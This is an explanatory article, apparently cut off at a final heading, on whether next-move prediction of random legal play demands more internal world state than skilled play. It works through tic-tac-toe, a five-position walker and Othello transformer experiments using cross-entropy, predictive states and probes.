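# Why predicting random legal play can demand more world state than predicting skilled play

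## Predicting moves without seeing the board

Researchers often train neural networks to predict the next move in a game from a list of the previous moves, without showing them the board or giving them the rules. Because every move depends on the position, a network that predicts well may represent some of the position internally, and since the early 2020s researchers have run experiments to find out how much. The answer seems to depend on how the players chose their moves. A common argument is that predicting random legal moves requires a network to track more of the position than predicting skilled play does. Evaluating this argument requires a few definitions from statistics and automata theory, and some knowledge of how researchers test whether a network represents the board.

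### A game as a hidden state

Chess, Othello and tic-tac-toe can all be described in the same way. The *world state* is the full situation that the moves so far have produced. It can include more than the positions of the pieces. In chess, for example, the right to castle depends on whether the king has already moved, which a diagram of the board doesn't show. A fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and the next move. Each state has a *legal set*, the moves that the rules allow there. Once the game is over, the legal set contains only an end-of-game symbol. The predictor is given only the *history*, the sequence of moves so far.

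In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat such worlds as deterministic finite automata. These automata have a finite set of states, a finite set of moves, a start state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the move. Every illegal move leads to a reject state, which no move leaves. Board games fit this description, and so do taxi rides, where the state is the current intersection and the destination, and the moves are compass directions.

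Tic-tac-toe is small enough to work through by hand. The squares are numbered 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom, and X moves first. The history 1 5 2 9 puts X on squares 1 and 2 and O on squares 5 and 9. O failed to block the top row, so X can now win on square 3. The legal moves are 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8.

In *random legal play*, each of those five moves is equally likely. *Skilled play* is goal-directed and concentrates most of the probability on a few legal moves. Here, a skilled X nearly always takes square 3. The skilled player's figures are only illustrative.

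| Next move | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal play | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Skilled play | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

This skilled player sometimes makes mistakes, so every legal move has a positive probability. A way of playing with this property is called a *full-support policy*. A player who always took square 3 would not have one.

### The loss and its minimum

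A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, takes a sequence of tokens (here, moves) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the average over the training games of $-\log_2 q(m \mid h)$, where $q(m \mid h)$ is the probability the network gave to the move $m$ that the player made after history $h$. The loss is measured in bits because the logarithm is base 2. A move given probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a move given probability 1/8 has a loss of three bits.

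Suppose that after history $h$ the players choose move $m$ with true probability $p(m \mid h)$. Writing $p$ and $q$ for short, the expected loss splits in two:

$$-\sum_m p \log_2 q \;=\; -\sum_m p \log_2 p \;+\; \sum_m p \log_2 \frac{p}{q}.$$

The term $-\sum p \log_2 p$ is the entropy of the players' choice, and the network cannot change it. The remaining term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when $q = p$. This follows from $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Setting $x = q/p$ and averaging over the moves with $p > 0$ gives $\sum p \ln (q/p) \le \sum q - \sum p \le 0$. So only the true conditional distribution reaches the minimum. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves the two-outcome case by calculus, showing that if the outcome has probability $a$, the expected score $a \log q + (1-a)\log(1-q)$ is strictly concave in $q$ and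 peaks at $q = a$.

In the tic-tac-toe position, the lowest possible expected loss is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits for random play, but only about 0.18 bits for skilled play because the skilled player's move is nearly certain. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the predictor has much information about the board. Using the skilled-play probabilities to predict random games raises the expected loss at this position to about 6.1 bits.

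The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each conditional on the moves before it. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a model with accurate conditional probabilities at every step therefore also gives the correct probability of the whole sequence.

Histories that never occur in the training games contribute nothing to the loss, so a model can reach the minimum loss whatever it predicts after them. How much this matters depends on *coverage*, the share of possible states and moves that appear in the training data.

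### Summaries that lose nothing

A predictor need not keep the whole history. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives an example in which someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands A with probability 0.8, the other with probability 0.2. After the tosses AAB, Bayes' rule puts probability 0.8 on the A-heavy coin, so the chance of another A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Every sequence with one more A than B gives the same 0.68, whatever its order or length. The difference between the two counts is therefore a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the history that predicts as well as the whole history does. R. A. Fisher's original notion concerned summaries that keep all the information in the data about an unknown parameter, whereas the summary here only has to preserve the prediction.

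In tic-tac-toe, the histories 1 5 2 9 and 2 5 1 9 lead to the same board. If the players choose their moves based only on the board, the board is a sufficient statistic, and a predictor can discard the order of the moves. But if the records mix strong and weak players, the order may matter because, as with the coin tosses, early moves are evidence about who is playing.

Discarding too much of the history measurably worsens prediction. Chedid takes two equally likely histories with next-symbol probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and merges them into one summary. The best prediction from that summary is (0.5, 0.5), which raises the loss by about 0.53 bits per symbol compared with predicting from the full history. No later processing of the summary can undo this increase. If the network then reads the summary badly and outputs (0.6, 0.4), the loss rises by another 0.03 bits, but better training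 of the output layer could remove that part.

Here, *excess loss* means the increase in prediction loss, in bits per move, from ignoring information. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) gives the general formula, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from each history's true next-token distribution to the average distribution of all the histories merged with it, averaged over histories. Excess loss is zero exactly when the summary merges only histories with the same next-token distribution. *State demand* is how much of the world state a predictor needs to reach a given excess loss.

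### One move ahead, or the whole game

"Predicts as well" can refer to the next move alone or to the whole future of the game. In tic-tac-toe, the history 1 5 2 9 puts X on squares 1 and 2 and O on 5 and 9, while 1 2 5 9 puts X on 1 and 5 and O on 2 and 9. Both leave the same five squares empty, so the legal moves are the same, and under random legal play so are the next-move probabilities. A summary that only has to predict the next move can therefore treat the two boards as the same without losing accuracy. But if X then plays 3, the first game ends because X has completed the top row, and only the end-of-game symbol can follow, while the second game continues. A summary that has to predict the whole future must therefore distinguish the two boards.

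The *next-move partition* groups world states by their legal sets alone, ignoring later moves, so it puts these two boards in the same group. Hong makes the same distinction for language models. Hong's "predictive sufficient" statistic is sufficient only for the next token, and sufficiency for several tokens ahead is a stronger condition.

In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield put two histories in the same class when they give the same probabilities for every possible future. They call these classes causal states, though *predictive states* is a plainer name. The classes can be built in stages. The first stage groups histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The second splits any group whose histories disagree about the next two symbols, the third does the same for the next three, and the process stops when longer futures produce no more splits. Under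 random play, the two boards in the example are in the same group at the first stage and in different groups at the second.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that predictive states are a sufficient statistic, that no equally accurate summary is simpler, and that the simplest one is unique apart from histories of probability zero. Their theorems concern stationary processes, which, unlike board games, run forever with unchanging statistics. But the core of the argument still holds for finite games. Any summary that predicts the whole future exactly must give different values to histories with different futures, so it can split predictive states but never merge them.

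They also show that the current predictive state and the next symbol together determine the next predictive state. Someone tracking a game this way can update the state after each move without looking back at earlier moves.

A transformer can use attention to read earlier moves whenever they become relevant, so it could predict every game perfectly without ever holding the full position in one place. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "belief state" for any summary sufficient to predict all future tokens. It proves that a network's internal vector must be a belief state if two conditions hold: the vector yields the correct next-token distribution, and the vector together with the next token yields the next vector. Ordinary next-token training imposes only the first condition. After 1 2 5 9 in a random game, for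 example, a network trained this way could list the empty squares, and check for three in a row only once X has played on square 3.

### What the rules fix and what the data can reveal

Predictive states depend on who is playing, since they concern probabilities. *Continuation classes* are coarser and depend only on the rules. Two histories belong to the same class if exactly the same legal move sequences can follow them. All finished games of tic-tac-toe fall into one class, even if their boards differ, because only the end symbol can follow them. The histories 1 5 2 9 and 1 2 5 9 fall into different classes because the continuation 3 4 is legal after 1 2 5 9 but illegal after 1 5 2 9.

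By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, proved in the 1950s, a finite automaton can recognise the set of legal move sequences if and only if the number of continuation classes is finite. The smallest such automaton has exactly one state per class, and for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be long, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the next move alone will distinguish the two states.

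Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, consider whether perfect knowledge of the distribution of observations, as if from unlimited data, determines a model's hidden parameters. Strictly, it never does in models with discrete hidden classes, because renaming the classes doesn't change any observation. With $r$ classes there are at least $r!$ equivalent labellings, so statisticians usually settle for identifying the parameters up to renaming. Models that differ in more than their labels can also be indistinguishable. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, make the general point for hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits symbols. They note that if a different model produces the same distribution of sequences,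 no amount of data can separate the two.

In a game, a feature of the world state is *identifiable* if one can recover it from the probabilities of the observed move sequences. Consider a version of tic-tac-toe in which every X move also toggles a lamp under the table that has no effect on play. The lamp is part of the world state, but it is not identifiable, because the move records are the same as they would be without it. Training on those records does not push a network to represent the lamp.

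### Looking for the board inside a network

The simplest test is *top-1 legality*. Experimenters give the network a history of moves and check whether the next move it rates most probable is legal. In the taxi setting, a direction is legal if a street leads that way from the current intersection, and the end symbol is legal only at the destination. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole automaton if, after every legal history, it gives positive probability to exactly the legal moves. Top-1 legality is a much weaker requirement, because a model passes if it ranks any one legal move first after each history, regardless of the probabilities it gives the other legal moves.

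A *probe* is a small classifier that experimenters train to read the world state from the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute to make a prediction. Vafa and colleagues use a linear probe on the last layer to predict the current intersection, and run the same probe on a transformer with random weights as a baseline. Since the experimenters supply the names of the states, the renaming problem does not arise. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a readable form, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. A linear probe may also fail because the information is stored in a form it can't read.

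Vafa and colleagues designed two metrics that evaluate predictions beyond the next move and need no access to the model's activations. Both count a move as accepted when the model assigns it a probability above a threshold, which was 1 per cent in their main runs.

The *compression* metric starts from one state and two different histories that lead to it. For taxi rides, the experimenters generate the histories by walking backwards at random through the street map. For Othello, they simulate 1,000 random games and pick a board that at least two of them reached. They then sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after one history and check whether it accepts every move in them after the other. A single rejected move gives the pair a score of zero. Thirty samples can miss a move that the model would reject, so the score tends to be too high.

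The *distinction* metric compares two different states, using one history that leads to each. Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill–Nerode boundary as the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second only at the last move. For example, if 1 2 5 9 leads to the first state and 1 5 2 9 leads to the second, 3 4 is on the boundary. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is correct under the rules.

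Suppose a model tracks which squares are empty but not who holds the others. Its top move is legal after both 1 2 5 9 and 1 5 2 9. Its compression is also perfect, because two routes to the same board leave the same squares empty. But it gives identical outputs after those two histories even though the boards differ, so its recall on that pair is zero. A model that memorised every history as a separate position could instead tell different boards apart but miss that two routes lead to the same one.

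The threshold can mislead when the training games are skilled. A perfect predictor of the skilled player in the table gives four legal moves half a per cent each, and the distinction metric counts all four as rejected. Predicting the player correctly can therefore lower recall, even when the model makes no error about the board. The compression metric is less vulnerable to this problem. If the player looks only at the board, a perfect predictor gives the same output after two histories that reach the same board, whatever the threshold. Vafa and colleagues also tried other thresholds and acceptance rules based on the top-ranked moves, but rules like these still have trouble distinguishing an illegal move from a legal one that the players rarely choose.

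In the last test, the *detour test*, the model plays out a game or a taxi ride by always taking its top move, except that with a set probability the experimenters replace its choice with another legal move. In the random version they draw that move at random from the legal set, and in the adversarial version they use the legal move that the model ranked lowest. The score is the share of games or rides that stay legal to the end. For taxi rides they also make sure that a valid route to the destination, within the limit of 100 directions, still exists after each detour. The test is demanding because the model must track the state through unfamiliar histories, but these are much less familiar to a model trained on skilled play than to one trained on random play. Skilled players rarely or never produce such histories, so the training loss did little to constrain the model's predictions there.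 A collapse under detours can therefore come from poor coverage in the training data as easily as from a failure to track the state in ordinary games.

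## The argument worked out on a five-position walk

Many researchers expect random games to teach a network more about the world than good games do. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, trained some of their chess networks on random games because earlier results on Othello and taxi routes pointed that way. They also give a reason. Next-move training on strong players' games, they write, doesn't let a network distinguish illegal moves from legal moves that are merely bad. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

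1. A network at the minimum of its training loss gives every move its true probability.
2. In random legal play, each of the $n$ legal moves has probability $1/n$ and every other move has probability zero, so exact prediction means getting the whole legal set right after every history.
3. The legal set depends on the world state, so a network can't get it right every time without tracking that state.
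4. A skilled player nearly always makes one of a few moves, and simpler patterns in the history are enough to predict them. A network can therefore reach a low loss while ignoring much of the state.
5. Training on random play therefore makes a network represent more of the world state than training on skilled play does.

Step 1 follows from the formula for cross-entropy, and step 2 follows from the definition of random legal play. The rest of the argument is less certain, and a world small enough to calculate by hand shows why.

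### A walker between two walls

A walker stands on one of five positions in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. On each turn the walker moves left (L), stays (S) or moves right (R). Walls prevent L at position 1 and R at position 5. Each record gives the starting position and then only the moves, but a reader can work out the current position by starting from the first position and adding one for every R and subtracting one for every L.

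The random walker chooses among the legal moves with equal probability. The skilled walker's goal is position 5, so it moves right until it gets there and then stays. On 2 per cent of turns, the skilled walker instead makes one of the other legal moves, with equal probability if there are two.

| Position | Random walker: L, S, R | Skilled walker: L, S, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0.02, 0.98 |
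| 2, 3 or 4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 |
| 5 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.02, 0.98, 0 |

Because of the slips, both walkers have full-support policies. The next-move partition has three groups, in which positions 1 and 5 are each alone and positions 2, 3 and 4 are together. Looking two moves ahead separates 2, 3 and 4, because LL is legal from 3 and 4 but not from 2, and RR is legal from 2 and 3 but not from 4. So each of the five positions is its own continuation class.

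### Exact prediction of random play

Under random legal play, the predictive states are exactly the continuation classes. To prove this, let $C(h)$ be the set of legal move sequences that can follow history $h$, and let $n(h)$ be the number of legal moves immediately after $h$. A legal sequence $m_1 \dots m_k$ then follows $h$ with probability

$$P(m_1 \dots m_k \mid h) \;=\; \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n(h\,m_1 \dots m_{i-1})},$$

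and an illegal sequence has probability zero.

Suppose two histories $h$ and $h'$ have the same legal continuations, so that $C(h) = C(h')$. The moves available after $h\,m_1 \dots m_{i-1}$ are those that extend $m_1 \dots m_{i-1}$ to a longer sequence in $C(h)$, so the same moves are legal at every step after either history. Every factor in the product is therefore the same, and every future has the same probability after $h$ as after $h'$. Conversely, if every future has the same probability after both histories, then $C(h) = C(h')$, because the legal sequences are exactly those with positive probability.

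*Enumerating Finitary Processes* (Johnson, Crutchfield and colleagues, 2010) uses the same fact to list small random processes by computer. The paper covers hidden-state machines in which every arrow leaving a state is equally likely. The arrows in such a machine fix the probabilities, so the algorithm records only where each arrow leads.

So an exact predictor of the random walker's whole future must distinguish all five positions. *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* (2026) cites a theorem that two minimal machines of this kind are identical, apart from the names of their states, if they generate the same distribution of sequences. Unlimited records of the random walker would therefore be enough to reconstruct the row of five positions and its walls.

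This supports the third step of the argument, but only for the parts of the world state that affect which moves are legal, now or later. A predictor of random play has to track those parts and doesn't need to track anything else.

### Exact prediction of skilled play needs at least as much

The argument fails if "predict" means predicting exactly and the skilled player gives every legal move a positive probability. Take any such full-support policy, including one that depends on the whole history. The probability of a future sequence is the product of its moves' probabilities, so it is positive exactly when the sequence is legal. If every future sequence has the same probability after two histories, then those histories have the same legal continuations. By the previous proof, they are in the same predictive state under random play.

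Replacing random play with another full-support policy can therefore split predictive states but never merge them. So among full-support policies, random legal play requires the fewest distinctions for exact prediction.

The skilled walker who slips 2 per cent of the time has five predictive states, the same as the random walker. A walker who patrols the row, turning around only at positions 1 and 5 apart from occasional slips, has eight. Predicting this walker requires the direction of travel as well as the position, so positions 2, 3 and 4 have two states each and the ends have one each. The direction is a fact about the walker rather than the row of positions. But in games where part of the board doesn't affect which moves are legal, predicting skilled play can require more information about the board than predicting random play.

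*The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) claims that each group of minimal machines that differ only in their transition probabilities contains exactly one machine with equal probabilities. The patrolling walker is also an exception to this claim. If its moves are equally likely, its direction of travel stops mattering, so the eight-state machine is no longer minimal and reduces to five states.

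A policy that leaves out some legal moves can merge states, but only if the remaining moves don't distinguish them. A walker who always stays put produces the same record, SSSS…, from every position, so an exact predictor can ignore the position. A walker who heads right without ever slipping never moves left, yet the five positions still have different futures, because four, three, two, one or no R moves remain before the walker settles.

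For full-support players, then, the common argument works only if we tolerate some error. An exact predictor must distinguish a probability of half a per cent from zero, but a predictor that misses the difference may do only slightly worse.

### The cost of ignoring the position

How much it loses depends on what else the predictor remembers. The figures below are long-run averages for summaries that discard the starting position.

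Over a long walk, the random walker makes each particular legal move from each particular position equally often. There are 13 such combinations, two at each end and three at each of the other positions, so each has frequency 1/13. The walker spends 2/13 of the time at each end and 3/13 at each middle position. A predictor that has the position faces two equally likely moves at the ends and three elsewhere, so its expected loss is

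$$\tfrac{4}{13}\log_2 2 + \tfrac{9}{13}\log_2 3 \approx 1.405 \text{ bits per move.}$$

A predictor with no memory can do no better than the overall frequencies of the moves, which are 4/13 for L, 5/13 for S and 4/13 for R. Its loss is

$$\tfrac{8}{13}\log_2\tfrac{13}{4} + \tfrac{5}{13}\log_2\tfrac{13}{5} \approx 1.577.$$

The difference, 0.172 bits per move, is the excess loss from ignoring the position.

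Remembering the last move hardly helps. After an R, the walker is equally likely to be at 2, 3, 4 or 5. Averaging over these positions gives probabilities of 3/8 for L, 3/8 for S and 1/4 for R, with an entropy of 1.561 bits. The figure after an L is the same by symmetry. After an S, all five positions are equally likely, and the next move is S with probability 2/5 and L or R with probability 3/10 each, which gives 1.571 bits. The average loss is

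$$\tfrac{8}{13}(1.561) + \tfrac{5}{13}(1.571) \approx 1.565,$$

so the excess is still 0.160. The same calculation with the last *two* moves gives 0.152.

In the long run, the skilled walker steps from 4 to 5 as often as from 5 to 4. If $f_i$ is the share of time spent at position $i$, then $0.98 f_4 = 0.02 f_5$. Similarly, $0.98 f_3 = 0.01 f_4$, and so on down the row. The walker therefore spends 97.98 per cent of its time at position 5, 2.00 per cent at 4 and 0.02 per cent at 3. Positions 1 and 2 together account for about two moves in a million.

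The entropy of the next move is 0.1414 bits at position 5 and 0.1614 bits at positions 2 to 4, so a predictor that has the position has an average loss of 0.1418 bits per move. The overall move frequencies are 0.0198 for L, 0.9604 for S and 0.0198 for R, so a predictor with no memory has an average loss of 0.2800 bits per move. The difference between the two losses is 0.138 bits, not far below the random walker's 0.172.

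The last move makes the difference here. After an L, the walker cannot be at position 5, so R is the favourite. After an S, the walker is at position 5 in all but about two cases in 10,000, and the remaining uncertainty about the position costs 0.0028 bits. After an R, the walker is at position 5 about 99 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty costs 0.080 bits. The cost after an L is negligible. Weighting by how often each move occurs gives

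$$0.9604 \times 0.0028 + 0.0198 \times 0.080 \approx 0.0043.$$

| What the predictor remembers | Excess loss, random walker | Excess loss, skilled walker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.172 | 0.138 |
| The last move | 0.160 | 0.0043 |
| The position | 0 | 0 |

This example shows the common argument in its strongest form. If a predictor already uses the last move, also learning the position improves its predictions nearly forty times as much in random play as in skilled play.

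It also depends on long walks, because the last move is a good substitute for the position only when the skilled walker spends nearly the whole record at the wall. Suppose every walk starts at position 3, lasts ten moves and has no slips, so that the record is always RR followed by eight S moves. After an R, the next move is R once and S once, so a predictor that uses only the last move loses one bit each time. That is two bits over ten moves, or 0.2 bits per move, which is more than the random walker's figure.

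The proof about full-support policies counts the distinctions that a predictor must make. *Computational Mechanics* instead measures memory by the entropy of the predictive state, the average amount of information about the past that a minimal exact predictor stores. Both walkers have five predictive states, but the same frequencies give an entropy of about 2.30 bits for the random walker and 0.14 bits for the skilled one, who is nearly always in the same place. By this measure, exact prediction of the random walker takes more memory. A network that predicts the skilled walker exactly must still distinguish all five positions, even though four of them rarely come up.

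### Trading memory against error

Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies lossy compression, gives a general account of this trade-off. Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, apply it to prediction. They let a summary $R$ of the past be as coarse as one likes, and look for the summary that minimises

$$I[\text{past}; R] \;+\; \beta\, I[\text{past}; \text{future} \mid R].$$

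Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable carries about another. The first term is the memory the summary uses. The second is the information about the future that the summary discards, weighted by $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, the best summary approaches the predictive states. At lower values it merges some of them, and *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) calls the results "lossy causal states".

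How much memory a predictor can save depends on the process. Still and Crutchfield work through a binary source with six predictive states, where the predictor sees five past symbols and predicts two future ones. Their best four-state summary loses only 0.5 per cent of the predictive information, three states lose 2 per cent, two lose 9 per cent, and one loses all of it. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, describe a source that repeats 0011 forever. Its past carries exactly two bits about the future, which give its position in the cycle, and every bit of memory saved loses a full bit of prediction.

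The amount of state needed to predict a walker therefore depends on how much error is tolerated, so saying that one kind of play "requires more state" than another means little without specifying the tolerance. At zero error, both walkers require all five positions. At a tolerance of 0.005 bits per move in a long walk, knowing the last move is enough to predict the skilled walker, but knowing the last two moves still leaves the excess error for the random walker thirty times too high.

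### Sixty squares and ten legal moves

The saving can be much larger on a bigger board. Suppose a game has 60 squares where a move might go, and 10 of them are legal. In random play, a predictor that ignores legality can only spread its probability over all 60 squares, which costs

$$\log_2 60 - \log_2 10 = \log_2 6 \approx 2.58 \text{ bits per move.}$$

Now suppose a skilled player makes one favoured move with probability 0.98 and splits the remaining 0.02 evenly over the other nine legal moves. A predictor that has the favoured move but ignores legality gives that move 0.98 and spreads 0.02 over the other 59 squares. It pays only when the player makes one of the nine rarer moves, and the excess is

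$$0.02 \times \log_2 \tfrac{59}{9} \approx 0.054 \text{ bits.}$$

That is almost fifty times less than in random play. But that calculation assumed the predictor already knew the favoured move. If the favourite could be any square and the predictor has no idea which, it again has to spread its probability evenly over all 60 squares, and its excess loss is 5.70 bits, more than twice the figure for random play. Knowing the legal set would cut that by 2.58 bits, to 3.12 bits, the same reduction as in random play. So knowing which moves are legal adds almost nothing to predicting skilled play only when the predictor has already identified the favourite some other way.

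The favourite move is a function of the world state. Whether simple patterns can identify it is an empirical question that no theorem about sufficient statistics answers. For the walker, the last move nearly always revealed it, but in the earlier tic-tac-toe position, a predictor needs the top row of the board to see that X will take square 3. A strong chess move may depend on pieces all over the board.

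*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) looks for simple patterns directly by taking runs of two to six tokens from Othello and chess games and counting how many also occur in a training set of games that people played to win. These counts differ clearly between held-out games played to win and random legal games. The paper also tests how often a predictor that uses only the last few tokens produces a legal move in random games. The argument requires knowing how well such a predictor finds a skilled player's favourite move, which neither test measures.

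### What a single activation vector must hold

The argument so far has been about what information the best predictor needs. Its last step is about what information a network represents, which can be different.

When a network predicts the walker's next move, it only has to distinguish position 1, position 5 and everything in between to give the right probabilities. These three groups are the same for both walkers, so the final activation vector doesn't have to encode more for random play than for skilled play. A recurrent network, which carries a state forward and can't look back at earlier moves, has to keep track of all five positions. A state that only recorded "somewhere in between" wouldn't determine whether a move to the right reaches the wall. A transformer can recount the L and R moves instead.

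Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, use a small example to prove that a network can predict the next token perfectly even if its vector lacks the state. The data consist of two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so the network can produce the same vector after A as after B, and that vector contains nothing about which sequence the network is reading. The network still achieves the lowest possible loss, because it looks back at the first letter when it has to predict the third.

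Predicting further ahead doesn't necessarily close the gap. Hu and colleagues' second example has four equally likely sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where the first letter determines whether the third repeats the second. After either D or S, the second letter is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the third. A network that predicts these two letters separately can therefore ignore the first letter until it has seen the second and needs both to predict the third.

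*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) only hypothesises that a transformer predicting as well as possible holds everything relevant to the future somewhere across its layers. Still and colleagues show that maximising predictive information without penalising memory fails to single out the predictive states, because any finer summary predicts just as well. The cross-entropy loss has no memory penalty, so training on it doesn't single them out either.

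Step 5 therefore needs evidence from trained networks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) provide some in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They adapted networks trained on walks much like this one and on Othello to new tasks, and found that the networks tended to generalise by the set of legal next moves rather than by the full state.

### Coverage, data volume and target noise

Experiments that replace skilled games with random ones usually change several other things too, and each of these could make random data look better or worse even if predicting both kinds of game required the same amount of world state.

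The most obvious difference between the two records is coverage. The random walker is at position 1 for two moves in every 13, while the skilled walker, in one long record, is there about once in 47 million moves. A network trained on the skilled record may never see the left-hand wall, and if it then predicts an illegal L there, the reason is missing data. An experimenter could correct this without changing the skilled walker's policy by starting many skilled walks at position 1.

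Good coverage of individual moves is not enough. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains networks on real games and tests them on random ones. The same 1,968 moves occur in both sets, but the positions and the sequences of moves differ. Coverage can also change while the players still choose at random. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) uses a dataset of 20 million Othello games that leaves out one of the four opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree.

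The amount of data often differs as well. In the taxi experiments of Vafa and colleagues, the random-walk training set had 91 million sequences and the shortest-path set had 2.9 million. Volume can matter a lot even when the policy stays the same. Balogh and Jelasity tested their chess networks against an opponent that makes random legal moves. Networks trained on 500,000 random games eventually made an illegal move in 95.4 per cent of test games, compared with 67.3 per cent for networks trained on 10 million random games.

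The training targets are also noisy, because after each history the data contain only the move the player happened to make, not the probabilities of all the moves. Teoh and colleagues call such targets sparse. In the state with ten legal moves, it takes about 29 visits on average for random play to include every legal move at least once. If one move has 98 per cent of the probability and the other nine share the rest equally, it takes about 1,270. Random games therefore reveal the full set of legal moves with much less data, although with unlimited data both kinds of play would reveal it. This may be the most practical reason to expect models to learn the rules better from random games, but it concerns sample size, not how much state the best predictor needs.

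Balogh and Jelasity remove this noise in some of their networks by replacing the single move with a target that covers all legal moves. The target gives equal probability to each piece that can move, then divides that probability equally among the squares the piece can reach. Legal moves are therefore not all equally likely, since some pieces have more moves than others. They report that networks trained on random games were often more robust with these targets. But many networks trained this way, especially on large datasets, failed abruptly once a game ran past 150 moves, the limit in the training data. Over whole games the random opponent did better against them, and it drew an illegal move in 87.4 per cent of games against the networks trained on 10 million games.

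They also apply the full targets to games between strong players, so the network trains on positions from skilled play but has to predict something close to random legal play. Comparing this network with an ordinary one trained on the same games changes only the targets, while comparing it with a full-target network trained on equally many random games changes only the positions.

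## Othello: random games against championship games

The belief that a network learns more about the world from random games comes largely from experiments on Othello. A network trained on random Othello games almost never ranks an illegal move first, while a network of the same design trained on championship games does so about once in twenty moves. But the two training sets also differed in ways other than the players' skill.

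### Why a legal move depends on distant discs

Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and Black moves first. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Each new disc must trap a straight line of opposing discs, in any direction, between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't trap anything misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. A game has at most 60 moves, and the player with more discs at the end wins.

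Suppose Black opens at C5, which turns the disc on D5 black. White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. If White plays C6, Black can play F4 next, because the white disc on E4 lies between F4 and the black disc on D4. If White plays C4 instead, the disc on D4 turns white. F4 is then illegal, because the line from F4 runs through three white discs and ends at an empty square. In both cases F4 is empty and its neighbour E4 is white. Whether Black can play F4 depends on the colour of D4, two squares from F4, which White changes by playing C4, three squares from F4.

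Discs never leave the board and the history lists every square played, so it is easy to work out which squares are full. Their colours are harder to work out because a disc can change colour many times. The history also doesn't record missed turns, so a predictor has to infer whose move it is. To predict random play, it needs these facts wherever they affect which moves are legal, although many different boards have the same legal moves.

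### Two networks and their errors

In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one network on championship games and another on random games. They collected 140,526 championship games from two websites and trained on 80 per cent of them, or about 112,000. For random play, they generated 20 million games for training and 3.8 million for validation. Both networks were eight-layer transformers that received only the list of squares played.

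| Test | Championship games | Random games | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top move is illegal | 5.17% | 0.01% | 93.29% |
| Squares wrong, best nonlinear probe | 9.4% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Squares wrong, best linear probe | 23.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |

The nonlinear probe is a small two-layer network that classifies each square as black, white or empty. It gets about six squares per board wrong for the championship network and about one for the random-play network. Guessing "empty" every time would get about 30 wrong. The linear probes barely beat the untrained baseline, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later showed that the random-play network does encode the board linearly, with discs represented as the mover's or the opponent's rather than as black or white.

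Li and colleagues repeated the probe experiments 100 times with different random seeds. The standard deviations of the nonlinear error rates were at most 0.1 percentage points, so noise in the probes doesn't explain the gap between the two networks. The best layer for reading the board also differs. In the championship network the probe is most accurate at the fourth layer, and its error rate rises to 12.4 per cent by the eighth. In the random-play network the probe's accuracy keeps improving until the seventh layer.

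The 0.01 per cent figure counts only the top move, so it makes the random-play network look closer to perfect than it is. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves, including moves to occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Averaged over 1,000 games, the total rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. That probability is unavailable for legal moves, so the network's excess loss at that point is at least $-\log_2(1-0.071) \approx 0.11$ bits. The common argument assumes a network at the minimum of its loss, which this network hasn't reached even with 20 million games.

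Li's team also checked whether the random-play network was just memorising games. They trained another network on the 20 million random games that leave out the opening move C5. On games that weren't in its training data, its top move was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time. Some boards that follow C5 can also arise from other openings, so a few of the test boards may have appeared in training, though by different routes. Still, a network that had only stored its training games couldn't have done this. The result also shows that a network trained on random play can almost always pick legal moves even when its training games leave out a whole branch of the game tree.

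### How the random games were made

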